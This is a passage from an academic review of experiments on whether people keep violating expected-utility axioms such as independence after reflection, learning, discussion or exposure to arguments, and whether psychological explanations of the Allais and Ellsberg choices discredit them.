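The arguments hardly changed the number of violations, which went from 60 to 61, or about 41 percent of subjects, but they did change the kind. At first the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais choices and the reverse pattern, and afterwards there were 50 of the first and 11 of the second. The Osnabrück economists conclude that Allais was right that violating the principle can be reasonable. They also find his argument more persuasive than Savage's, since 31 people moved from obeying the principle to making the Allais choices and only 16 moved in the opposite direction.

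The comparison of 31 with 16 is misleading because more people read Allais's argument. Allais persuaded 31 of his 87 readers, or 36 percent, while Savage persuaded 32 of his 60, or 53 percent. Even among Savage's readers who had started with the Allais choices, at least 38 percent switched. The final figure of 50 also includes 31 people who had read only the argument for the choices they ended up making. The other 19 had read Savage's argument, and 17 of them had made the Allais choices from the start.

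Those 17 people, 12 percent of the sample, are the most likely to have endorsed their departure on reflection. They saw their violation, read the argument against it, and repeated it when money was at stake. Another 54 people obeyed the principle throughout, although they had read Allais's argument against doing so. Neither number is an exact count of people who endorsed their choices on reflection, because no group chose again without reading an argument. Some people in each group may have repeated their choices out of habit, and some who switched may have been choosing more or less at random. The fall in the reverse pattern is easier to interpret, because nobody defended it and most people who had chosen it gave it up when they read Savage.

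Subjects may have switched to please the experimenters. The Osnabrück economists reply that people who only wanted to please would have switched equally often whichever argument they read. But a wish to please could still account for some of the switching in both groups. Better evidence comes from a later Osnabrück experiment, in which subjects who read one argument were as likely to switch as those who read both.

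The same economists published a follow-up in 2025, which Bayle and colleagues count as further confirmation that people keep violating independence after hearing the argument for it.

### Mistakes and intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but changed features that critics said favoured the axioms. They removed the opposite rules and called the genuine ones "choice assistants". In the third stage, participants could revise any of their decisions, including choices that had obeyed a rule and decisions to turn a rule down. They saw all the choices that bore on one rule together. The main results come from 237 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn, who earned about €26 on average.

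Herweg and colleagues tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a rule they call consistency, but not independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule of the same name only requires people to answer the same question in the same way, and hardly anyone would deliberately break it. Under Herweg and colleagues' rule, two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes are interchangeable, however the prizes line up across the tickets. Someone who anticipates regret cares how the prizes line up, so she has a reason to break this rule.

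They chose lotteries that would give such a person reasons to break the other rules too. One pair, adapted from an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, was:

| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. Yet there is a 20% chance that someone who picks the first gets nothing when the second would have paid €30. If regret is the square of the shortfall in euros, as in the earlier examples, the average regret is about 195 for the first lottery and 122 for the second. In the original experiment, 42% of subjects chose the dominated lottery.

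The axioms were less popular when the experiment left out the opposite rules. Eighty-three percent of subjects selected stochastic dominance, 68 percent transitivity, 54 percent consistency and 40 percent branch independence. As in the earlier experiment, selecting a rule made people no less likely to break it.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person revised her choices to obey the rule and, at the end, wanted the rule. They call it intentional if she still broke the rule after the revision stage and did not want the rule. They studied 237 people and four rules, which gave 948 cases. In 59 percent of these the person never broke the rule, and 16 percent fitted neither definition. In the remaining quarter, about 70 percent of violations were intentional and the rest were mistakes. The intentional share was 45 percent for stochastic dominance, 73 percent for transitivity,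 75 percent for consistency and 91 percent for branch independence.

The paper claims that 52 percent of the people it can classify reject at least one axiom on purpose, but it can classify fewer than half of its subjects. Of the 237 subjects, 26 never broke a rule, 26 made only mistakes, and 55 committed only intentional violations. The other 130 were less clear, and some of them treated one violation as a mistake but stood by another. The 55 people with only intentional violations are 23 percent of all subjects.

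The word "intentional" may also suggest more thought than some of these people gave the matter. The person had changed her mind about the rule in only 29 percent of the intentional cases. In the others she had turned it down in the first stage, sometimes perhaps because she liked making her own decisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it has little reason to select it. But the computer showed these people what the rule would have chosen before they finished, and they still didn't choose it. They had seen the conflict, but nobody had given them an argument on either side.

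### Why the results differ

The most important difference between Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and the Bonn one is whose revisions count. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, people face a conflict only if they selected a rule and then broke it. Someone who rejects independence at the start and then violates it is clearly departing from it deliberately, but she never reaches the third stage. The Osnabrück economists objected to this exclusion, and Herweg and colleagues measured its effect by dropping from their own data everyone who had initially rejected a rule. The intentional share fell to 13 percent for stochastic dominance, 43 percent for transitivity, 45 percent for consistency and 63 percent for branch independence.

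About 30 percentage points of the disagreement come from who is included. Nielsen and Rehbeck start with people who endorse an axiom, so they find out whether those people will live up to it, as Savage did. To find out how many people accept the axiom on reflection, an experimenter also has to include those who never liked it. The Bonn design includes them, but it relies on a guess about why they didn't like it.

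Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, like the Osnabrück economists, suspect that an axiom looks better beside a nonsensical opposite, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw no reason why anyone might want to break it. The lower endorsement rates in Bonn, where subjects didn't see the opposite rules, fit this suspicion. But Herweg and colleagues also changed the wording, the diagrams and the pool of subjects, so they can't attribute the fall to the missing rules alone. Without those rules, they also can't tell how many people would have accepted any rule at all. Bayle and colleagues found such people when they offered 451 Americans on Prolific the independence of irrelevant alternatives and its opposite. Of these, 78 percent selected the axiom and 51 percent selected its opposite, so at least 29 percent selected both, although the two rules always conflict.

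The way the lotteries were displayed mattered less than Herweg and colleagues had expected. They thought people would stand by violations more often when they could see how the prizes lined up, and therefore what they might regret. They tested 112 more people with Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer display, which lists only prizes and probabilities. The share of violations that were intentional was much the same as before, at 83 percent for transitivity, 71 percent for consistency and 87 percent for branch independence. Nobody violated stochastic dominance, because the new display made it obvious which lottery was better. In the main experiment, people seem to have violated dominance because they didn't see it or because they cared about how the prizes lined up, and the plainer display removed both reasons.

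Pressure from the experimenter could push subjects in either direction. In the Osnabrück experiment, economists presented an argument to subjects, who may have given way out of respect for them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the pressure came from subjects' own earlier decision to select the rule, which the screen showed beside their lottery choices. This removes the economists' authority, but people also like to appear consistent, and subjects who had rejected the rule weren't under that pressure. Slovic and Tversky's subjects rarely gave in to written advice, which suggests that respect for the experimenter doesn't have much influence in these settings.

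Finally, the experiments test different axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure of 47 percent is an average over all six axioms, and stochastic dominance supplies 194 of the 468 conflicts, mostly because it had more questions and subjects broke it more often. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data so that axioms with more questions or violations no longer counted for more within each person's results. They then compared how often people corrected violations of an axiom with how often they corrected violations of its opposite. Over all the axioms together, people still corrected violations of the axioms more often than violations of their opposites. For individual axioms, however, Bayle and colleagues found a reliable difference only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own statistical method also finds one for branch independence.

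Finding no difference between a rule and its opposite doesn't always mean that people reject the rule. Subjects changed their lottery choices in 79 percent of conflicts with consistency, more than for any other rule. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for consistency because so few people selected its opposite that it produced only seven conflicts. The result for independence is much firmer, since the online experiment had hundreds of conflicts with both the rule and its opposite and still showed no reliable difference.

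Their own online experiment tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom for which the mistake interpretation was most likely to hold. As in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people corrected violations of that axiom more often than violations of its opposite, but the rates were 21 and 7 percent, compared with 71 and 17 percent in the laboratory. Most online subjects left their violations uncorrected even though nearly everyone finds the axiom reasonable. So when people don't correct a violation of independence, we can't safely infer that they have thought about the axiom and rejected it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, or that they may find it harder to grasp and so not see the violation even when someone points it out.

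The sharpest remaining disagreement is about branch independence, which matters most for the Allais choices. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, nobody whose choices conflicted with the rule dropped it, while in Bonn 91 percent of the clear-cut violations were intentional. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's result rests on one question and 22 conflicts, all among people who had selected the rule, whereas 60 percent of the Bonn subjects rejected it at the start. The Osnabrück experiment tested the same principle but also gave subjects reasons. About half of those who had violated the principle gave way to Savage's argument, a result between the other two.

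All the experiments with real money used lotteries with stated probabilities, so they didn't test Ellsberg's choices. Among these experiments, only Slovic and Tversky's asked about those choices, and its questions were hypothetical, so it can't show whether people would keep avoiding the unknown urn after reading Raiffa's argument and Ellsberg's reply.

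## Experience, feedback and group discussion

Practice might lead people to follow expected utility without any argument for it. The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but don't know them at first, and discover them by facing similar decisions repeatedly, with good incentives and feedback on the outcomes. If so, someone who makes the Allais choices may simply lack experience with such decisions.

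In learning by thought, a person makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, or revises her choices, without seeing results. In learning by experience, she sees the lottery played out each time. Only learning by thought resembles reflection. If she already knows the odds, she learns nothing relevant to the choice from a result, since a bet with an 80% chance of winning had that chance even if she lost. Gilboa's test excludes regret over a lost bet for the same reason. Experience may still correct her picture of the odds if, as its defenders can argue, nobody grasps what a 1% chance is like from the number alone. But she can gain that without necessarily thinking about independence.

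### The same choices, with and without results

*Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) compared the two kinds of learning directly. Each of the 52 subjects faced 15 common-ratio problems. In each problem, they chose between a safe and a risky option, then between the same options with the chances of winning scaled down. Only half of the subjects saw the results of their choices. The table shows how often each pattern of choices occurred in the first three and last three problems, with 78 pairs of choices in each column.

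| Pattern | With results, first three | With results, last three | Without results, first three | Without results, last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then risky (Allais's pattern) | 26 | 12 | 27 | 36 |
| Risky, then safe (the reverse) | 14 | 6 | 18 | 21 |
| Safe both times | 16 | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| Risky both times | 22 | 38 | 19 | 10 |

Violations of independence fell from 40 to 18 among people who saw results and rose from 45 to 57 among people who only thought, although the second group had 26 people and the rise may be chance. Five of those 26 chose Allais's pattern in every one of their last ten problems, and a sixth chose the reverse pattern twelve times in a row. Nobody who saw results settled into either pattern for the last ten problems. Thinking seems to have made the six people in the second group more consistent in their own choices but no closer to following the axiom.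 They are plausible candidates for people who endorse violating independence after reflection, but nobody had shown them the axiom, so they may not have known they were violating it.

In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* (2009), van de Kuilen measured how much weight 62 people gave to different probabilities. When people saw a result after each choice, their weights moved towards the probabilities themselves, which are the weights expected utility requires. This did not happen when people repeated the choices without seeing results.

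When the odds are unknown, the findings are the opposite. In *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) had 63 South African students bet on an urn of 100 balls, 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue. The students knew only the total. They answered 15 pairs of questions that tested the sure-thing principle, and about half of them saw a ball drawn after every question. These students learned a good deal about the urn. At the end they guessed, on average, that 54 percent of the balls were blue, while the others guessed 36 percent. But they kept violating the principle about as often as before. Violations fell only among the students who saw no draws, by about one percentage point per pair, from 22 percent on the first pair to 9 percent on the last.

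Nicholls and colleagues found this result puzzling and offered no explanation, but some weaknesses in the experiment make it less puzzling. The group that saw draws violated the principle about 13 percentage points more often from the start, despite random assignment. Someone who saw a ball between the two questions of a pair could also have changed her estimate of the urn and answered differently without breaking any axiom. Most violations were also not of the kind that Allais or Ellsberg would defend. In each pair, the first question offered a sure amount, and the second removed part of the guarantee. Allais's pattern is to take the sure amount and then gamble, but most violators gambled first and then played safe.

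Other studies of learning by thought also report a decline in violations. Birnbaum and Schmidt's *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing* (2015) found that participants violated independence less often in later rounds than in earlier ones, and were less likely to answer the same question differently. They also violated coalescing less often. Coalescing is the rule that a 10% chance of $50 is the same as two separate 5% chances of $50. When Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise risky choices without new information, the revised choices were closer to expected utility on the whole.

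Some of this improvement probably comes from better arithmetic. Schmidt and Seidl, in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, traced the common-ratio pattern to failures of coalescing (adding together the chances of the same outcome). Their subjects obeyed independence when the problem was presented as a lottery over lotteries. Anyone who violates independence by failing to add chances together would presumably want to correct it, but Allais's defence never depended on that mistake.

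### Which axioms people learn slowest

*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments on learning by thought. Its 308 subjects in Britain and Germany chose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. They could also decline to choose, at a cost of 50 pence or cents if that question was the one that counted. Between the first round and the fifth, the share of subjects whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24 to 40 percent, and the average time per decision fell from about 21 seconds to 8.

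The table gives the share of subjects who broke each rule at least once in a round.

| Rule | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 62% | 33% |
| Transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| First-order stochastic dominance | 7% | 3% |
| Stable attitude to risk | 36% | 26% |
| Independence | 32% | 25% |
| Completeness (always choosing something) | 16% | 15% |

A stable attitude to risk means that someone who prefers the less spread-out of two lotteries with the same average payoff does so in every such pair. Violation rates aren't comparable across rules, because subjects had many chances to break some rules and only one chance per round to break independence. The changes in those rates are more informative. Violations of transitivity halved, while violations of independence fell by less than a quarter, a drop just short of the usual standard of statistical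 significance. Someone choosing at random would break independence about half the time on this test, so a rate of 25 percent after five rounds is not especially low.

Dohmen and Gerasimou think people were slow to learn to follow the independence axiom partly because the lotteries were hard to compare. One lottery gave a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20, and the other a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24. The second choice offered the same prizes at half these chances. Both lotteries in each pair had the same average payoff, and neither was plainly safer. Their slow learning may therefore not reflect resistance to the axiom.

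Some people's first and last choices from the same pair differed. The experimenters asked them which lottery they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen later. In 71 percent of cases, people named the later one. This is the best sign that repetition helped people find out what they wanted. It doesn't show that they found independence convincing, because each question was about only one pair.

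Completeness hardly changed. Twenty people declined to choose between the two halved lotteries on all five occasions. Dohmen and Gerasimou connect this with Amartya Sen's distinction between options a person hasn't yet ranked and options she maintains can't be ranked. But those two lotteries had the most awkward probabilities and the lowest payoffs, so some people may have declined to avoid the effort of choosing.

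### A mistake that survives training

Persistence alone is weak evidence of endorsement, as a dispute between psychologists has made clear. Michael Birnbaum had found that most people choose a dominated lottery if the dominance is hidden. Neil Stewart and others thought that a little training would cure them. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, report how they tested this together. One of their problems used 20 tickets:

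| Lottery | 17 tickets | 1 ticket | 1 ticket | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | £96 | £96 | £14 | £12 |
| Worse | £96 | £90 | £12 | £12 |

With this layout, only 18 percent of people chose the worse lottery. When the display grouped equal prizes, so that the better lottery had 18 tickets for £96 and the worse one had two for £12, 68 percent chose the worse one. The training let people switch between the two displays at least six times and told them to compare the lotteries ticket by ticket. Afterwards they chose from the grouped display again.

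The share choosing the worse lottery fell by 11 percentage points. In a second experiment with 1,998 people, it fell from 70 to 59 percent after training and stayed at about 66 percent in a control group that waited instead. Variations on the training lowered it by 16 to 20 points, which still left more than half choosing the worse lottery. Neither letting people say they were indifferent nor training them before they had made any choice made much difference.

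In one version, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also asked which lottery was more likely to yield a better outcome. About half of the 395 subjects chose the worse lottery both before and after training, and said each time that it was the likelier to do better, so they were making a factual mistake rather than defending a considered preference. The stakes were low, since only one participant would receive a prize, and some people may have clicked through the training. Even so, a clear mistake survived practice and instruction about as well as the Allais choices do. To defend the Allais choices, it is therefore not enough to show that people keep making them; a defender also has to find people who can describe the options correctly and still prefer A and D.

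### Cognitive ability

If expected utility were where clear thinking leads, people who think more clearly should follow it more closely, but the difference is small. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave their subjects a 16-question reasoning test. Higher scores were weakly correlated with fewer inconsistent choices, at about 0.12. Subjects who learned to choose consistently by the last round had answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 58 percent among those who never did. The corresponding scores for expected utility in particular were 63 and 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

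Education matters more for dominance. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite earlier work by Birnbaum in which about 70 percent of high school graduates, 60 percent of people with bachelor's degrees and 50 percent of people with doctorates chose the dominated lottery. Among people with doctorates who had read about decision making, 42 percent still chose it.

Ability therefore seems to help people most in following rules that nobody wants to break. The evidence on independence is mixed, because the better puzzle-solvers in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study were more willing to drop the axiom when it conflicted with their choices.

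### Deciding together

People often reflect with others, and a group can catch errors that its members would miss alone. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found in 2007 that groups chose dominated options less often than individuals. Group decisions seem to reduce violations of independence much less. John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling studied common-ratio problems in 1999 and found that groups were no more consistent with expected utility than individuals. Bettina Rockenbach and co-authors reported in 2007 that teams also violated the theory about as often as individuals, but that over a whole series of decisions teams earned more on average while taking less total risk.

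Teams may therefore become better at weighing averages against risk without becoming better expected-utility maximizers. Risk neutrality, or always taking the higher average payoff, is a special case of expected utility, so a risk-neutral group would obey independence. But "take the higher average" is an easy argument to make when discussing small sums, and a person could accept it there without thinking it settles the choice between A and B.

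Discussion has a clearer effect on ambiguity aversion. Steffen Keck, Enrico Diecidue and David Budescu (2014) found that groups made more ambiguity-neutral choices than individuals, as did people who decided alone after discussing the problem. Compromise within the group can't explain the second result. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) reported that conversation moved people towards neutrality when they had a financial reason to persuade each other.

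This is some evidence that ambiguity aversion is less stable under discussion than the Allais choices. Perhaps the argument for neutrality is easier to explain to a partner, since nobody can say why an unknown urn should hold fewer red balls than black ones. Conformity could also shift choices toward neutrality if most participants were neutral to begin with. Ellsberg's colleagues, who discussed the urns with him at length, did not all come to agree.

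### Accepting an axiom or playing the averages

The strongest convergence in these experiments came from people who saw results. They may have come to treat the safe and scaled-down problems alike because they now saw them as the same problem, or because they had begun to treat each gamble as one of many, so that gains on some would make up for losses on others. A person can do the second without changing her attitude to a single gamble.

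In Buchak's theory, repeating a gamble can change an agent's choices without changing her risk function. An agent whose utility equals dollars and whose risk function is the average of p and p² prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If she faces the first problem five times and considers her total winnings, five independent gambles are worth about $15,049 to her, compared with $15,000 for five certain payments, so she gambles. Her choices in the two problems now agree, and an experimenter would record that she had learned to obey the axiom.

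Van de Kuilen and Wakker's data partly fit the portfolio explanation. Among people who saw results, pairs with two risky choices rose from 22 to 38, as playing the averages would predict if the risky option had the higher average, which it usually does in common-ratio problems. But pairs with two safe choices also rose, from 16 to 22, and the portfolio explanation doesn't cover people who became consistent without taking more risk.

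Learning from results to play the averages can't explain much of what Dohmen and Gerasimou found. Their subjects saw no results, and the lotteries in the independence test had equal averages, so the averages gave them no reason to prefer one over another. Allowing for indifference, 53 people made choices that fitted expected utility in all 75 decisions, and 52 of them were risk-averse. People who only think about their choices can evidently be both cautious and consistent, but the slow progress on independence shows that thought alone doesn't make most people consistent.

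Experience can also mislead people. Those who learn from results tend to underweight rare events, partly because they seldom see them. Someone who plays B twenty times will probably never draw the ticket that pays nothing, and may conclude that she can ignore it. Harman et al. (2015) found that people learning Allais's gambles from experience could overweight or underweight rare outcomes, depending on when they encountered them. Those who ended up choosing consistently had explored the options more and had chosen the better-paying one more often.

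The two interpretations predict different behavior in a single large choice. Someone who has accepted independence should obey it when she is offered a million dollars once, but someone who has learned to choose what pays best on average over many rounds has no reason to, because she is choosing only once. None of these experiments made such an offer after the practice rounds.

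## Whether psychological explanations discredit these attitudes

Some psychologists and economists ask what causes people to make the Allais or Ellsberg choices, and a few conclude that the causes discredit the choices. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Suppose you feel sure that a colleague is dishonest, and then learn that a hypnotist planted the feeling. You have no new evidence that he is honest, but your feeling is no longer a reason to think he is dishonest.

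Applied to someone who chooses A and D, the argument has four steps:

1. Some mental process, such as a habit of misjudging probabilities, caused her attitude.
2. The process would have caused the same attitude whether or not there was a good reason for it.
3. She has no other support for the attitude.
4. Her attitude is therefore no evidence that choosing A and D is reasonable.

To discredit these attitudes by explaining their cause, experimenters have to show that the proposed psychological process is at work in the people who make these choices, not only that it could produce them. To claim that the process ignores reasons, a theorist needs an account of good reasons that doesn't presuppose expected utility. If he assumes that only probability-weighted averages count, every other process will fail his test. Whether a person has other support for her choices depends on what she can say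 after thinking about them, which experiments on first reactions don't test. Even if every step succeeds, the argument removes a piece of evidence against the independence axiom without showing that the axiom is correct.

The Allais choices may also express a taste, and tastes don't usually need reasons. A liking for coffee isn't discredited by having a cause. But a preference can rest on a false belief, as when someone orders decaffeinated coffee to stay awake. The strongest debunking explanations are therefore those that attribute the Allais choices to a misunderstanding of what the options offer.

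### Misjudged odds

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people replace probabilities with decision weights. The weights are usually higher than the probability for small chances and lower for large ones. Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people choose, and as Wakker (2025) points out in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, they thought this habit must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

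Probability weights alone can't show that anyone has made a mistake. For lotteries without losses, the later version of prospect theory uses the same formula as Buchak's theory, so the same choices fit someone who misperceives a 99% chance and someone who perceives it correctly but gives it less weight. Discrediting these choices as mistakes therefore requires evidence of misperception.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford suggested in 2021 that the brain represents amounts of money imprecisely, as it does brightness or loudness, and compensates by moving its estimates towards typical values. Suppose a person wants only the highest average payoff, but a prize twice as large as another seems only about 1.74 times as large (2 to the power 0.8). To give up a certain $10, she will want an even chance of about $23.78 rather than $20, so misperception alone makes her look cautious.

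Imprecision about money can't produce the common-ratio pattern, because dividing both chances of winning by four doesn't change how the two prizes compare. Imprecision about the odds can produce it. For example, the pattern could arise if someone moves every uncertain chance a fifth of the way towards 50% and then chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

| Option | True chance | Chance as she treats it | Value to her |
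|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 100% | 100% | $3,000 |
| Chance of $4,000 | 80% | 74% | $2,960 |
| Smaller chance of $3,000 | 25% | 30% | $900 |
| Smaller chance of $4,000 | 20% | 26% | $1,040 |

She takes the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, as Allais expected. But she has failed by her own standard and would presumably want to know that.

Some evidence suggests that people do respond too weakly to the odds. *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) defines cognitive uncertainty as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given her own preferences. It cites studies in which people who report more cognitive uncertainty respond less to changes in the facts of a problem.

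However, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that people showed the common-ratio pattern less when they were less certain of their choices, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. When asked why they were uncertain, people most often gave as their main reason that they couldn't know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues took this to mean that people often report low confidence without thinking that they could have chosen better. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. When people gave that main reason, 74 percent of their answers to the new question were that the risk made it hard to tell which option was best.

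Enke and Graeber also accept that cognitive uncertainty doesn't always indicate a mistake, and that nobody has settled whether the common-ratio pattern is a mistake. They suggest that such patterns may reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. If so, some people who choose the certain prize haven't yet worked out what they want, so they have no considered attitude to discredit.

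### Lotteries without the risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) describes a direct test for mistakes. Each lottery is a set of 100 boxes containing money, and the subject receives the contents of one box at random. A "mirror" is the same set of boxes, but it pays a hundredth of their total contents. If ten boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery offers a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror pays exactly $2.50. Since a mirror involves no risk, anyone who values this one at more or less than $2.50 has made a mistake.

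Oprea's subjects misvalued "mirrors", which pay a lottery's average payoff with certainty. They overvalued the mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of a gain and undervalued the mirrors of lotteries with a large one, as prospect theory says people do with the lotteries themselves. The subjects who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries furthest from their average payoff. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that theories of risk try to explain comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options, not from attitudes to risk.

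In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attributed its results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and these subjects chose dominated options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, because someone who names a random amount between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is too much for 10% of $25 and too little for 90% of it. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median subject valued mirrors at or near their true worth but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

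Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that their error rate fell sharply as they answered them. He also showed that even among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, as were about three-quarters of the deviations. But when the true value is near the bottom of the scale, there is more room to err upwards, so a few careless people can produce this result too. His better evidence is that, within this error-free group, those who misjudged mirrors most also departed furthest from the average with lotteries.

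Even if Oprea is right about mirrors, the same answer can be a mistake about a mirror and a reasonable attitude to a lottery, unless the same faulty process produced both. All the boxes in a mirror count, so its value is their average by simple arithmetic. Only one box in a lottery counts, so someone who says that its value is the average needs an argument. Samuelson, for example, argues that independence is rational because the events in a lottery exclude one another. Wakker agrees. He also thinks that better experiments will confirm Oprea's basic finding, and that it supports prospect theory as a description of irrational choices.

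Bernheim and colleagues compared the common-ratio pattern in risky and riskless tasks, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They noticed that riskless tasks designed to look like lotteries may lead people to think they are lotteries. When they emphasized that there was no risk, or counted only the tasks that people had understood, the pattern was much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. They attribute the remaining pattern in the riskless tasks to causes that don't imply a mistake about risk.

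This is the most direct evidence on whether complexity explains the certainty effect, and it suggests that most of the effect has another cause. People may still have made mistakes in the risky choices. Bernheim and colleagues also checked whether people understood the facts of each problem, and misunderstandings did not explain the common-ratio pattern. But the same checks missed many plainly wrong choices in the riskless tasks, and they may miss even more when there is risk.

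### Breaking more basic rules

If the Allais choices express a distinctive attitude to risk, people who violate independence should at least rank their options consistently and avoid dominated ones. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, tested all these requirements together. They asked 168 undergraduates to each divide a budget among three assets 50 times, at varying prices. Each asset paid out in only one of three equally likely states.

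In this experiment, anyone who buys more units of one asset than of a cheaper one violates dominance. For example, if two assets cost 1 and 2 per unit, one unit of the first and two of the second cost 5. Two units of the first and one of the second cost only 4 and give the same chances of the same payoffs.

Dembo and colleagues measured how much of her budget a subject would have to be wasting for her choices to fit each theory. Twenty-seven subjects fitted some consistent ranking exactly, but none fitted one that respects dominance. Fitting a ranking that respects dominance required an average waste of 12.5 percent of the budget, and requiring expected utility as well raised this only to 14.8 percent. For 85 percent of subjects, the failures of ordering and dominance were larger than the extra failure of independence, and for 39 percent there was no extra failure. Regret theory allows cyclic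 preferences, but it doesn't explain these choices, because everyone who failed to rank options consistently also contradicted herself about a pair of options.

This supports the debunker's suspicion that much of what looks like an unusual attitude to risk is ordinary error. It also weakens the case for the rival theories as descriptions of how people choose. In later work on the same data, expected utility captured 85.1 percent of the predictable variation in choices, and its rivals captured 85.2 percent.

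The experiment is less informative about A and B. With three equally likely states, the only probabilities were one-third, two-thirds and certainty, so nobody had to compare 99% with 100%. Dividing a budget among three assets on a screen is also much harder than choosing between a certain million and a gamble. Not every subject was merely inconsistent, since one repeatedly bought equal amounts of two of the three assets at different prices, which rank-dependent utility can explain but expected utility can't.

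### Monkeys and independence

Monkeys also violate independence. *Risky choice*, a study of three monkeys, reports that mixing both options with the same lottery reversed their preferences in 8 percent of cases and changed how strongly they favoured an option in 46 percent. It attributes these violations to the animals giving distorted weights to probabilities.

In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) gave two macaques and 126 people similar problems. The monkeys chose between chances of up to half a millilitre of water in more than 42,000 trials, and the people chose between chances of up to $20. Both monkeys showed the Allais pattern in some problems and the reverse pattern in others. A formula fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well (correlations of 0.81 and 0.83), but a formula fitted to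 the people's violations of independence didn't predict the monkeys' violations (correlation of 0.08).

The human results depend on the analysis. In the 2023 version of the study, people's choices showed no significant violation of the independence axiom when averaged. The published version, *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (Seak, Jain and colleagues, 2025), reports that both people and monkeys violated the axiom over a broad range of probabilities. Some people's violations resembled the monkeys', and others differed. The differences reflected the shape of the utility function, which flattened as rewards grew for most people but became steeper for the monkeys.

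If the same process causes violations of expected utility in humans and monkeys, people's first reactions to the Allais problem probably depend little on reasoning, since monkeys presumably have no opinion about the value of guarantees. But the resemblance is too loose, and the animals too few, to establish a common cause. Even a common cause wouldn't discredit the attitude by itself. Monkeys also prefer more water to less, and nobody thinks this counts against wanting more of a good thing.

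### Attitudes that outlast the explanation

The simplest reply to these psychological explanations is that they account for a first reaction, while the dispute is about attitudes people keep after understanding the problem. In the Osnabrück experiment, a few people repeated the Allais choices after reading Savage's argument. Whatever produced their first answers, they had more information the second time.

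A psychological cause can keep affecting people who understand it. People who measure the two lines in an optical illusion still see one as longer, though they no longer believe it is. Savage was in a similar position when he corrected his answer to Allais's problem and still felt drawn to the old one. The question is whether someone would still act on such a feeling after learning where it came from. If she would, a debunker may suspect that she invented her reasons to defend a choice she had already made. That is possible, but he could say the same of Savage, who was already committed to his axiom when he arrived in Paris.

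The appeal of the axioms also has psychological causes. Kahneman and Tversky found that people simplify a choice by ignoring whatever the options share. In one of their games, a player has a 75% chance of going home with nothing, and otherwise gets either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. She must choose between the two before the game starts. Most people ignored the first stage and took the $3,000, but when the same overall chances were presented without stages, most preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Savage's table puts the shared prizes in one column, which makes them easy to ignore in the same way. If ignoring shared parts is just a way of saving effort, his sense that tickets 12 to 100 don't matter is open to the same debunking argument as the preference for A.

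If neither intuition counts as evidence, theorists have to rely on arguments such as Gustafsson's money pump. That argument depends on the premise that branches a person can no longer reach don't matter, which most people accept because it seems obvious. A debunker who distrusts what seems obvious needs another defence of that premise before using it.

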